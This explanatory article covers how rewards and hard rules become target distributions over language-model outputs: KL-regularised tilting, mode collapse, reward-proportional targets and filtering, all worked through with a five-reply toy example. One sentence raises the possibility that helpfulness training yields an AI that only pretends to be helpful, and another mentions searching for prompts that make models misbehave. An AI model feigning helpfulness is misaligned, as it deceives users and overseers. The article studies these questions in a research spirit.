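# Turning reward functions and hard constraints into probability distributions over language model outputs

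## Language models as distributions, and why maximising reward alone fails

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write, and it writes by sampling from those probabilities. Developers often want to change them, for example to make helpful answers more likely or texts containing insults less likely. One way is to specify the distribution they want, called the *target distribution*, and then sample from it directly or train a model to match it. To build a target distribution from a score for texts, developers multiply the model's probability for each text by an exponential of its score, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. For a hard rule, they set the probability of forbidden texts to zero and scale up the rest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat assistants, usually has a target of this kind as its optimum, though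 practitioners more often describe it as seeking a high score.

Maximising a score alone fails for a reason that has little to do with how good the score is. The failure is easiest to see when we write a language model's output as a distribution over whole texts.

### From tokens to whole texts

Most current language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the text. These probabilities come from training the model on large collections of text to predict each token from the ones before it (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*). The *base model* is the model before any reward or rule is applied.

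The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps. With x for the prompt, y for the output, y₁ to y_T for its tokens and a for the base model,

a(y|x) = a(y₁|x) · a(y₂|x, y₁) · … · a(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

If a model answers a question with "Yes", a full stop and the end marker, and these three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. A text of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of only about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so in practice one adds logarithms instead of multiplying. In training, the loss summed over single tokens equals the loss on the whole text, as Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) write out in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. So we can treat the model as a table with a probability for every possible response to a prompt without losing anything. *The Asymptotics of Language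 Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also defines a language model this way. When the prompt doesn't matter, we can write the probability of a response y as a(y).

### Rewards, rules and five replies

A *reward function* r assigns a number to each output, higher for better. For code, it might be the share of unit tests that a program passes, an example from *GFlowRL* (2026). Helpfulness and tact have no such test, so developers train a second model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, and use its score as the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that such a score is always a stand-in for people's preferences. The reward is usually given for the finished text, so an unfinished proof has no score of its own.

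A *rule* v assigns 1 to allowed outputs and 0 to forbidden ones. A rule can also serve as a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models to reason, the standard reward is 1 when the answer matches the reference answer, ignoring differences in formatting, and 0 otherwise (*Reaching Beyond the Mode*, 2026).

Real models have far too many possible outputs to list, so this example uses a support assistant that can give only five replies to a complaint. Reply A solves the problem, B and C are polite and somewhat useful, and D and E contain a banned word.

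| Reply | Base probability a(y) | Reward r(y) | Rule v(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The base probabilities come from a toy example in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), where the rewards are instead 1 for the first three outputs and 0 for the others. The base model breaks the rule in half of its draws. Its average reward is 0.10 × 3 + 0.22 × 1 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.70, and the reply with the highest reward is also the least likely.

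### Support, entropy and KL divergence

The *support* of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. All five replies are in the base model's support. Real autoregressive models typically have full support, meaning that every text, however absurd, has a probability above zero.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y),

where the sum runs over all outputs and, throughout, log is the natural logarithm. A distribution with everything on one output has entropy 0. Equal shares for five outputs give the largest possible value for five, log 5 ≈ 1.609. The base model above comes to 1.565, close to that maximum.

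*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution q is from another, p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y)/p(y) ).

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It also changes when one swaps them, because the average runs over q in one case and over p in the other. Take just two outputs, with p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1). Then

KL(q‖p) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368,

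KL(p‖q) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

The gap between the two directions can become infinite when q gives an output zero probability. Let q = (1, 0). Then KL(q‖p) is log 2 ≈ 0.693, but KL(p‖q) is infinite, because p gives half its probability to the second output and q gives it none. When training a model towards a target, the result depends heavily on which direction one minimises.

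*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that, for any distribution π, the negative KL divergence from the base model a, −KL(π‖a), equals the entropy of π plus the average of log a(y) under π. A distribution can therefore be far from the base model because it has narrowed, because it favours texts to which the base model assigns low probability, or both.

### What the highest average reward looks like

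Reinforcement learning in its plainest form adjusts a model π so as to raise its average reward,

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y).

In the five-reply example, J is a weighted average of 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so it cannot exceed 3. Moving one percentage point of probability to A adds 0.02 to J if it comes from B and 0.03 if it comes from D. J can be raised this way until A has all the probability, and only then does it reach 3. Entropy has by then fallen from 1.565 to 0, and the assistant gives the same reply every time.

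The size of A's lead makes no difference, so the best distribution would exclude B even if B's reward were 2.999. The base probabilities don't matter either, because a(y) does not appear in J. Training starts from the base model, but nothing in the objective keeps the result close to it. If we added a sixth reply, a garbled string with a base probability of one in a billion, and a faulty scorer gave it a reward of 3.1, the best distribution would put all its probability on that string. Maximising J therefore preserves the base model's fluency only to the extent that the reward measures it.

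When several outputs tie for the highest reward, more than one distribution maximises expected reward. Let the rule be the reward, so that A, B and C each earn 1 while D and E earn 0. Putting all the probability on A gives an expected reward of 1. So does dividing it equally among A, B and C, and so does (0.20, 0.44, 0.36), which keeps the base model's proportions among the allowed replies. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove more generally, in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, that any distribution that puts all its probability on correct outputs attains the maximum, however it divides that probability among them. Dymetman makes the same observation for any kind of reward whose maximum several outputs share, and adds that some rewards have no best distribution. For example, a reward of one point per exclamation mark has no maximum, because a text with more of them always exists.

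When several distributions tie on the objective, the training procedure determines which one the model reaches. Lochab and colleagues analyse this for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that draws a batch of outputs for each prompt and makes those that score above the batch's average more likely. A correct output that is already likely appears more often in the batch, so its probability gets a larger boost and it appears even more often in the next one. An output with a probability far below one divided by the batch size is missing from most batches. For example, with a probability of 0.01 and eight draws, it appears in about 8% of batches, and in the others it becomes less likely relative to the rest. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, the model started with equal probabilities for each but still settled on one, and which one depended on the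 luck of early draws.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse does not require bad luck. They study gradient ascent on J with exact averages and no sampling. They show that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between each outcome's probability times its advantage, where advantage is reward minus the current average. With the rule as reward in the five-reply example, the average is 0.5 and every allowed reply has an advantage of 0.5. The product is 0.11 for B and 0.05 for A, so B becomes more likely relative to A although both earn the same reward. The effect weakens as forbidden replies become rare, because the allowed replies' advantages shrink. The theorem also assumes that each outcome has its own adjustable number, whereas a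 language model shares its parameters among all its outputs, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the drift than for its speed in a real model.

Training on random samples can narrow a model's distribution even when the reward carries no information. Huang and colleagues consider a model that trains repeatedly on its own samples, each with a reward of 1. They prove that the model's entropy falls on average if entropy is concave along each update. They also predict and observe the same decline when every sample gets a reward of −1.

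However, entropy can fall because a model stops giving disallowed replies as well as because its allowed replies become less varied. If D and E lose all their probability and A, B and C keep their proportions, entropy drops from 1.565 to 1.051, but the allowed replies are as varied as before. Huang and colleagues separate the two effects by splitting total entropy into three parts: the uncertainty about whether an output is correct, the spread among correct outputs and the spread among incorrect ones. A fall in the spread among correct outputs is the loss to worry about.

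### Why a better reward does not help

Korbak and colleagues argue that the collapse would remain even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, though they grant that poor rewards and limited exploration both occur and make it worse. If training drew evenly from all possible texts, instead of from those the model is currently most likely to produce, the optimum would still put all its probability on the best text. The same would be true if the reward captured human preferences exactly for every possible text, and hardly anyone would want a model that can write only one thing, even if it is the best thing. Both arguments hold because they concern where the maximum of J lies, and exploration affects only whether training reaches it.

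The practical evidence they cite comes from models several generations old. In translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation, training these models for reward made their text less fluent and more repetitive. More recent criticism concerns reasoning models. Lochab and colleagues report that training on verifiable rewards often raises the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt but lowers the share it solves in at least one of many attempts.

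Korbak and colleagues partly concede, in a footnote, that one good output may be enough for a translation or a summary. They reply that a full distribution lets one measure how unsure the model is, and that the single most likely output is often poor, so methods that draw many outputs and compare them do better. Lochab and colleagues give another reason, which is that an allowed reply may later become unusable. In the worst case, it is the reply to which the model gives the most probability. A model that puts all its probability on one reply then has nothing left, while equal shares for A, B and C keep two thirds of the probability on usable replies, and the base model's proportions keep 0.56. These reasons matter little to somebody who needs one correct answer, once, and has a checker that makes no mistakes, so collapse onto a correct answer does them little harm.

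### Saying what one wants, and getting it

If maximising average reward is the wrong objective, the reward function alone does not determine what should replace it. Lochab and colleagues favour giving all correct outputs equal probability. Sinha and colleagues propose making probability proportional to reward, which in the five-reply example with rewards 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 gives 0.6 to A and 0.2 each to B and C. Neither proposal uses the base model's probabilities. This does no harm with five sensible replies, but across all the texts a checker would accept, equal probability makes a rambling proof as likely as a clear one. One way to avoid this is to include the base model's probabilities in the target distribution, although this also keeps the model's biases.

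Korbak and colleagues therefore separate specifying the desired distribution from approximating it. They follow probabilistic programming, where one first writes down a statistical model and then looks for an algorithm to compute with it. One can approximate the same target distribution either by training a new model or by sampling from the old one and discarding outputs that do not fit.

Either task can fail while the other succeeds. If the list of banned words omits a variant spelling, the target will include replies with that spelling, and a perfect sampler will produce them at the rate the target specifies. Or the target may be right, with 0.20 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.36 for C, but the trained model gives B nearly all the probability. This model never breaks the rule, so counting violations won't reveal the fault, but comparing the model's outputs with the target will.

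Better training cannot repair a bad target. If average reward is the only objective and a single text scores highest, the optimal model puts all its probability on that text, and a more powerful optimiser only reaches this collapse sooner. In practice, problems with the target and problems with training are harder to separate, because a given model cannot represent every target. Dymetman shows that when the target is out of reach, training can end in collapse even if the target is varied and the objective penalises moving away from the base model.

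## Writing a reward as a target distribution

Written as a formula, the base model reweighted by an exponentiated reward is

p(y) = a(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ a(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

For a prompt x, the *tilted distribution* is p(y|x) = a(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The *strength parameter* β is a positive number that sets how much the reward counts, and a smaller β gives the reward more weight. The *normalising constant* Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, and each prompt has its own.

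For the support assistant's five replies at β = 1, the formula multiplies A's probability by e³ ≈ 20.1 and those of B and C by e ≈ 2.72, and leaves those of D and E unchanged. The products are 2.009, 0.598, 0.489, 0.25 and 0.25. Dividing by their sum, Z ≈ 3.596, gives A a probability of 0.559.

| Reply | Reward | Base model | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.10 | 0.173 | 0.559 | 0.9986 |
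| B | 1 | 0.22 | 0.231 | 0.166 | 0.0007 |
| C | 1 | 0.18 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.0006 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.204 | 0.070 | 0.00002 |
| E | 0 | 0.25 | 0.204 | 0.070 | 0.00002 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.98 | 2.997 |

The replies with a banned word, D and E, make up 41% of draws at β = 4, 14% at β = 1 and about 0.003% at β = 0.25.

### Where the exponential comes from

Many other functions would also favour outputs with high rewards. The exponential follows from a particular way of penalising departures from the base model. Instead of the average reward alone, take the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model:

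J_β(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β · KL(q‖a).

The tilted distribution is the only distribution that maximises this objective. To see why, take the logarithm of the formula for p:

log p(y) = log a(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.

Now measure how far an arbitrary distribution q is from p, and substitute:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · [log q(y) − log a(y) − r(y)/β + log Z]

= KL(q‖a) − (1/β) · Σ q(y) r(y) + log Z.

The term log Z comes out of the sum unchanged because q sums to one. The other two terms equal −J_β(q)/β, and rearranging gives

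J_β(q) = β · [log Z − KL(q‖p)].

Z does not depend on q, so J_β is highest when KL(q‖p) is zero, which happens only when q = p. The maximum is therefore β · log Z, and any other distribution falls short by β · KL(q‖p). Dymetman, who gives this proof, adds that a higher J_β also means a lower KL(q‖p) within any restricted set of distributions. Among the models that a given network can represent, the one with the highest J_β is therefore the closest to p, as measured by KL(q‖p).

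At β = 1, the tilted distribution for the five replies scores log 3.596 ≈ 1.280. The base model scores 0.70, its average reward, because its divergence from itself is zero. Putting all the probability on A gives a reward of 3 and a divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.303, so it scores 0.697, slightly less than the base model.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot increase the objective, so the derivative of the objective with respect to q(y) is the same for every output. The derivative of the KL term contains log(q(y)/a(y)), so solving for q(y) introduces an exponential. Korbak and colleagues include the penalty in an adjusted reward, r(y) + β · (log a(y) − log q(y)), which is higher for outputs that are likely under the base model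 and lower for outputs that are already likely under q. When q is the tilted distribution, all outputs have the same adjusted reward. With β = 1, it is 3 − 2.303 + 0.582 ≈ 1.28 for A and 0 − 1.386 + 2.666 ≈ 1.28 for D.

Swapping the arguments of the penalty, so that it becomes KL(a‖q), gives a different target. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the best distribution under this penalty, β · a(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For the five replies at β = 1, λ is about 3.15 and A gets probability 0.66. At β = 0.25, A gets 0.91, but D and E still get about 0.02 each, over a thousand times more than in the tilted distribution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the direction of the penalty determines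 the family of targets.

The derivation also needs Z to be finite. Dymetman guarantees this by assuming that the reward has an upper limit, though some rewards without one work too. Suppose the reward is again one point per exclamation mark, and each additional mark makes a text ten times less likely under the base model. Each additional mark then multiplies the weight by exp(1/β)/10, so Z is finite and the tilted distribution exists only if β is above roughly 0.43.

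The formula describes the optimum of reinforcement learning only if the objective includes the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert notes that several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty. One can still write down a tilted distribution for such a model and sample from it, but it isn't the optimum of the model's training objective.

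### What tilting changes and what it keeps

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = a(y₁)/a(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Tilting therefore multiplies the odds between two outputs by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. The base model's odds of A against B are 0.10 to 0.22, or 0.45. At β = 1, tilting multiplies them by e² ≈ 7.39, which gives 3.36. Comparing two real texts this way doesn't require computing Z, which is a sum over every possible text. A small β magnifies small reward differences. At β = 0.01, a difference of 0.1, which could easily be noise in a learned reward, multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

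When two outputs have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and they keep their base-model ratio. The ratio of B to C stays at 0.22 to 0.18 in every column of the table. This is how the target keeps the base model's fluency and its biases. If 95% of a base model's acceptable stories have a hero with the same name and the reward doesn't depend on names, 95% of the target's acceptable stories will too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports that low regularisation strength and equal verifiable rewards, both common settings, tend to produce concentrated targets. Low variety in a trained model can therefore come from the target itself.

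Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies every weight and Z by exp(c/β), so the target stays the same. The constant can differ between prompts, because the target depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt. For example, a scorer that gives two extra points to every answer to a cooking question has the same target as one that doesn't.

Multiplying every reward by a constant changes the target in the same way as dividing β by that constant. Rewards of 12, 4, 4, 0 and 0 at β = 1 give the same target as 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 at β = 0.25. A value of β is therefore meaningless without the scale of the reward, and a β copied from another project works only if the two rewards have similar spreads.

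Repeated tilts also add up. Some developers train in rounds, using each round's result as the base model for the next. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, point out that if each round reaches its optimum, m rounds at strength β₀ are equivalent to a single tilt of the original model at β₀/m. A penalty that looks moderate in each round can therefore permit a very strong tilt overall. For example, four rounds at β = 1 would raise reply A's probability from 0.10 to 0.9986.

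Since an exponential is never zero, every output that the base model can produce remains possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that a model optimised with a KL penalty cannot collapse onto a few outputs, but this is true only in the sense that no probability reaches zero. At β = 0.25, all five replies are still possible, but a user would see something other than A only about once in 730 conversations. A reward of this kind also never completely removes a forbidden output, and even a tiny remaining probability may be too much.

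β also differs from the temperature setting that users of language models know. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, describe low-temperature sampling of whole texts as raising the base probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. With T = 0.5, this squares the probabilities of the five replies, and A falls from 0.10 to 0.046 because it was unlikely to begin with. Lowering β raises A to the top because its reward is high.

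Song and Zhu tested the formula on a real model. Listing every text is impossible, but if the reward depends only on which of a few choices a text expresses, one can sum the formula over all texts that express the same choice, and the probability of each choice follows the same rule. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to pick the next step in two simple tasks, one with eight safety tests and one with twelve checkpoints in a physics problem, and estimated the model's choice probabilities from 4,096 samples at each step. The formula's predicted changes, computed from the initial probabilities and the rewards, correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 in the first task and 0.89 in the second. However, they had to fit one scale factor per task, and the effective β was 3.04 and 3.45 times the nominal value, so training moved the model less than the ideal tilt would. The result supports the shape of the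 formula for choices among four to seven options, a much more limited setting than open-ended writing.

### The base model as a prior

The formula resembles Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis by multiplying its *prior* (the probability before the evidence) by a *likelihood* (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) and rescaling. Korbak and colleagues read the base model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence and the tilted distribution as the *posterior*, the updated probability. On this reading, the KL penalty turns reward maximisation into an update of the prior over text.

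A likelihood is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, but e³ does. Subtracting the highest reward from all rewards solves this without changing the target. The five rewards become 0, −2, −2, −3 and −3, and at β = 1 their exponentials are 1, 0.135, 0.135, 0.050 and 0.050. An inspector who passes every A, 13.5% of Bs and Cs, and 5% of Ds and Es would pass 17.9% of the base model's replies overall. A makes up 0.10/0.179 ≈ 0.559 of those that pass, as in the table.

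But one can invent such an inspector for any reward with an upper limit, even the number of commas capped at ten. The algebra therefore gives no reason to treat a reward as evidence about quality. This interpretation is informative only when the reward really is the logarithm of the probability of an event one cares about. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a sequence of posts by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, proposes producing rewards in this way. A person estimates the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property, and the reward is the logarithm of this estimate. Suppose the estimated chance that a customer finds the reply helpful is 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and C, and 0.1 for D and E. At β = 1, the target gives A 0.265, B 0.324, C 0.265, and D and E 0.074 each. If the estimates are right, this is exactly the distribution of the base model's replies among those that customers find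 helpful.

The formula represents a Bayesian update on the scorer's judgement only at β = 1. At β = 0.5, it squares each likelihood, as if two customers had independently found the reply helpful, and at β = 0.02 it is as if fifty had. Counting one scorer's judgement fifty times doesn't provide fifty judgements' worth of information, because any mistake in it is also counted fifty times. A small β can still be a sensible choice.

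Tilting by a reward learned from comparisons has a weaker justification. In the usual logistic model, the difference between two texts' rewards is the log odds that a rater prefers the first. A difference of 2 means odds of 7.4 to 1, or a preference for the first text in 88% of comparisons. At β = 1, tilting multiplies the base model's odds between the two texts by the rater's odds. This is a reasonable way to combine them, but comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the reward of a single text does not give the probability of any stated event.

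Hubinger and colleagues also ask what event a given reward conditions on. If the reward is 1 when a cat appears in a camera frame and 0 otherwise, they think the event is clearly that there is a cat in the frame. With a KL penalty, this holds only as β approaches zero, because at β = 1 the reward multiplies the odds of a cat by only 2.7. A reward for how beautiful people find the image does not correspond to such a clear event. A model that scores well may have learned to predict a more beautiful world, images that suit one rater's taste, or the work of somebody eager for the rater's approval. Training for helpfulness could likewise yield text from a helpful AI or from an AI that pretends to be helpful.

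For any prompt and reward function, the formula gives each output one definite probability. It cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same rewards, because both lead to the same target. The explanations make different predictions on new prompts, where nobody has measured the reward and the trained model has to generalise. Hubinger and colleagues suggest at least using a bounded reward when probability estimates are unavailable, since this limits the update. If all rewards lie within R of each other, tilting can change the odds between two outputs by at most a factor of exp(R/β).

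Critics also dispute using the base model as the prior, because it reflects what people tend to write on the web, which isn't necessarily good. They argue that anyone who wants the best answer should describe more accurately what makes an answer good and then optimise that. If variety matters, the reward should include it, for example by scoring each new attempt on whether it solves the problem given that the earlier ones failed. The KL penalty would then be a practical aid that keeps the model exploring and limits how fast it changes, so that a learned reward remains accurate.

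Defenders of the prior reply that nobody has a preference model that works on arbitrary text. They argue that the base model already contains much of what people know and accept, so the reward only needs to be accurate for fairly ordinary text. They add that a conditioned version of the original distribution is the right goal for a system meant to predict or report, whereas a system that acts in the world may need to choose the single best action. The case for the prior is therefore strong when the reward is a learned preference model, and weak when it is an error-free proof checker, at least if only correctness matters. Putting variety into the reward is also hard, because variety is a property of a set of outputs and r(y) scores only one. One would have to treat, say, ten answers as a single long output and score them together.

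*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* raises a more technical objection. An agent that doesn't yet know its environment has to consider what it could learn from each action. A popular method of treating reinforcement learning as inference handles this poorly, so it can do badly even in very simple problems. This matters for agents that search, call tools and learn from the results. The formula still holds for a single text with a known reward, because the text's score doesn't depend on what the model might learn.

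Korbak and colleagues list two gaps in their interpretation. It gives little help with choosing settings such as β, and it doesn't explain why, in other researchers' earlier experiments, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The formula produces this pattern when the tilt is weak, because the gain in average reward is then approximately the standard deviation of the reward under the base model times the square root of twice the divergence. For the five replies at β = 4, this approximation gives a gain of 0.22, and the actual gain is 0.24. But the approximation applies to a series of ideal targets, and a model partway through training may not match any of them.

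### Leaving out the base model

One can also drop a(y) and make probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β) alone. At β = 1, A then has probability 0.73, B and C have 0.10 each, and D and E have 0.04 each. This is the tilted distribution for a base model that assigns all outputs equal probability, and it maximises average reward plus β times entropy. Outputs with equal rewards get equal probabilities, so the distribution carries over no bias from the base model.

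A target proportional to exp(r(x)/β), with no base model term, leaves out the base model's knowledge of language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. If one string in 10¹⁰⁰ were readable, readable strings would need a reward about 230β higher than the rest to make up half the target's probability. Few rewards separate readable text from gibberish that sharply, and a learned reward is least reliable on strings unlike its training data. This target is suitable for choosing among a few sensible options, such as which of eight tests to run next, but for free text it requires a reward that already includes a measure of fluency.

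### Making probability proportional to reward

The reward-proportional rule uses the reward as the weight: p(y) = r(y)/Σ r(y). It gave the five replies probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. Rewards must not be negative, and their sum must be finite and above zero. This rule and the exponential rule respond very differently to changes in the reward.

| | a(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z | exp(r(y)/β), rescaled | r(y), rescaled |
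|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | Base-model ratio | Equal probabilities | Equal probabilities |
| Adding 1 to every reward | No effect | No effect | Evens out the target |
| Doubling every reward | Same as halving β | Same as halving β | No effect |
| Reward of 0 | Output stays possible | Output stays possible | Output becomes impossible |
| Negative rewards | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

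Adding 1 to every reward turns 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 into 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the target becomes 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The forbidden replies now have nonzero probability, although the ranking hasn't changed. The rule therefore needs a reward with a meaningful zero, such as a count of passed tests, rather than a preference model's score, which has no such zero.

*Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, are samplers trained to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. Hu and colleagues show why this can be useful in a small experiment on GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters. They prompted it for a random integer between 0 and 100, and its answers were far from uniform. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward for every valid number made most answers valid but left them heavily skewed. A tilted distribution would also be skewed at any β, because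 equal rewards preserve the base model's ratios between valid numbers. With GFlowNet training, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

The weight in a GFlowNet can be any positive function, so setting it to a(y)·exp(r(y)/β) makes the tilted distribution the target. Hu and colleagues mostly choose weights that include the language model's probabilities. In one example, a story begins with a hungry cat and ends with a sleepy cat that is no longer hungry, and the model has to supply the sentence in between. Each candidate sentence is weighted by the probability that the language model assigns to the whole story. Sampling in proportion to this weight draws from the exact posterior for the missing sentence. The prior and likelihood are both the model's own probabilities, so Bayes' rule applies without an invented inspector. *GFlowPO* (2026) lists later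 uses of GFlowNets in mathematical reasoning, puzzles and the search for prompts that make models misbehave, and gives greater variety as one of the main reasons.

Sinha and colleagues reach a reward-proportional target by changing ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it, so outcomes no longer get larger boosts just for being common. In their idealised analysis, the score that determines an outcome's probability changes at a rate of r(i) − p(i) · Σ r. At the base model, the rates for the five replies are 2.5 for A, −0.1 for B, 0.1 for C and −1.25 for D and E. All rates reach zero at the reward-proportional target. Adding a KL penalty gives a compromise between that target and the base model's distribution.

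They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers, and measured the share of valid answers that appeared in a model's samples. The share was 44% in causal inference, compared with 16% for GRPO, 90% in reconstructing three-dimensional shapes (GRPO: 32%) and 61% in a task on Boolean rules (GRPO: 10%). The method estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency within a batch, which works when many texts lead to the same recognisable answer. If a batch holds sixteen different essays, each has a frequency of one sixteenth, so the correction increases all rewards by the same factor and leaves their relative sizes unchanged. The target also covers only final answers. In one grid experiment, the model continued to reach both destinations but settled on a few routes to each.

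A reward-proportional target is therefore most useful when the outcomes are few enough to recognise and count, the reward has a true zero, and the base model's relative probabilities for valid outcomes are unwanted. Candidate molecules, causal hypotheses and random numbers are examples. A reward for an email or an explanation leaves out most of what makes the text readable. The tilted distribution is safer there because it keeps the base model's relative probabilities for outputs with equal reward.

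## Writing a hard rule as a target distribution

A tilted distribution makes forbidden outputs rarer but never removes them. To remove them, one multiplies the base model's probabilities by the 1-or-0 rule v(y) and rescales:

p*(y) = a(y) · v(y) / Z, with Z = Σ a(y) · v(y).

This distribution is the *filtered model*. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) used it in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* to control the 2019 language model GPT-2. For the support assistant's five replies, multiplying each probability by the rule's value gives 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0 and 0. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 0.5, gives the filtered model's probabilities, which are 0.20 for A, 0.44 for B, 0.36 for C, and 0 for D and E.

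Z is the total probability that the base model gives to allowed outputs. It is also the *acceptance rate*, the share of the base model's outputs that satisfy the rule. If 930 of 1,000 sampled outputs satisfy the rule, the estimate of Z is about 0.93.

The filtered model, p*, is the base model conditioned on the rule. Its probability for each output is the probability that the base model generates that output and the output is allowed, divided by the total probability of allowed outputs. This is the definition of a conditional probability. For most rewards, the Bayesian interpretation needed an invented inspector, but here the model is conditioned on a real event, that the output is allowed. Sampling from the base model until an allowed output appears therefore gives a sample from p*.

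### The closest compliant distribution

Many other distributions also obey the rule. Always giving reply A does, and so does choosing evenly among A, B and C. The filtered model is the one closest to the base model, and the proof takes two lines. Let q be any distribution that produces only allowed outputs. For each of these outputs, a(y) = Z · p*(y), so

KL(q‖a) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (Z · p*(y)) ) = KL(q‖p*) − log Z.

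The term −log Z is the same for every q, and KL(q‖p*) is zero only when q = p*. Any fully compliant model therefore has a KL divergence of at least −log Z from the original model, and only the filtered model achieves this minimum. For the five replies, the minimum is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The divergence is 0.75 when choosing evenly among A, B and C, and 2.30 when always giving A.

The minimum KL divergence from the base model depends only on how often that model already complies with the rule. Khalifa and colleagues required GPT-2's texts to contain a particular word, and reported how often each word appeared without the requirement. "US" appeared in about 7 texts in 1,000 and "Wikileaks" in about 8 in 100,000, so the minimum is 4.96 nats for requiring "US" and 9.43 for requiring "Wikileaks". For banning "US", it would be only 0.007 nats, because 99.3% of texts already comply.

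### What filtering keeps and what it changes

Korbak and colleagues use the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word but may otherwise behave normally. They multiply the base model's probability for each text x by an indicator b(x), then divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. The preprint defines b(x) as 1 if the text contains a curse and 0 otherwise, which is backwards, since it would produce a system that curses in every reply. The surrounding text makes clear that texts with curses should get probability zero, while all others keep their original probability "up to Z (hence no degeneration)".

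Filtering exactly preserves the ratios between the probabilities of allowed outputs. For any two allowed outputs, p*(y₁)/p*(y₂) = a(y₁)/a(y₂), because both probabilities are divided by the same Z. For example, B is 2.2 times as likely as A before and after filtering. No allowed output disappears or becomes more likely relative to another, so this target avoids the collapse that comes from maximising average reward.

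Dividing by Z changes little when Z is close to 1. If 2% of the base model's replies contain a curse, banning curses makes every other reply about 2% more likely. When Z is one in 10,000, every allowed output becomes 10,000 times as likely. The allowed outputs keep their relative probabilities, but users now see only a part of the base model's distribution that was rarely sampled before, and it may contain only poor text.

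Next-token probabilities change as well, even for harmless words. Suppose that replies A and D begin with "Sorry" and the other three with "Thanks". The base model then starts with "Sorry" 35% of the time and the filtered model only 20% of the time, because most replies that begin with "Sorry" go on to use a banned word. In general, the filtered model multiplies the base model's probability for the next token by

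(chance of ending up allowed after this token) / (chance of ending up allowed before it),

where both chances refer to text that the base model would go on to write. For "Sorry", this is 0.286/0.5, and 0.35 × 0.286/0.5 = 0.20. The filtered model therefore has to anticipate violations many tokens ahead, whereas blocking banned tokens one at a time does not and generally gives a different distribution.

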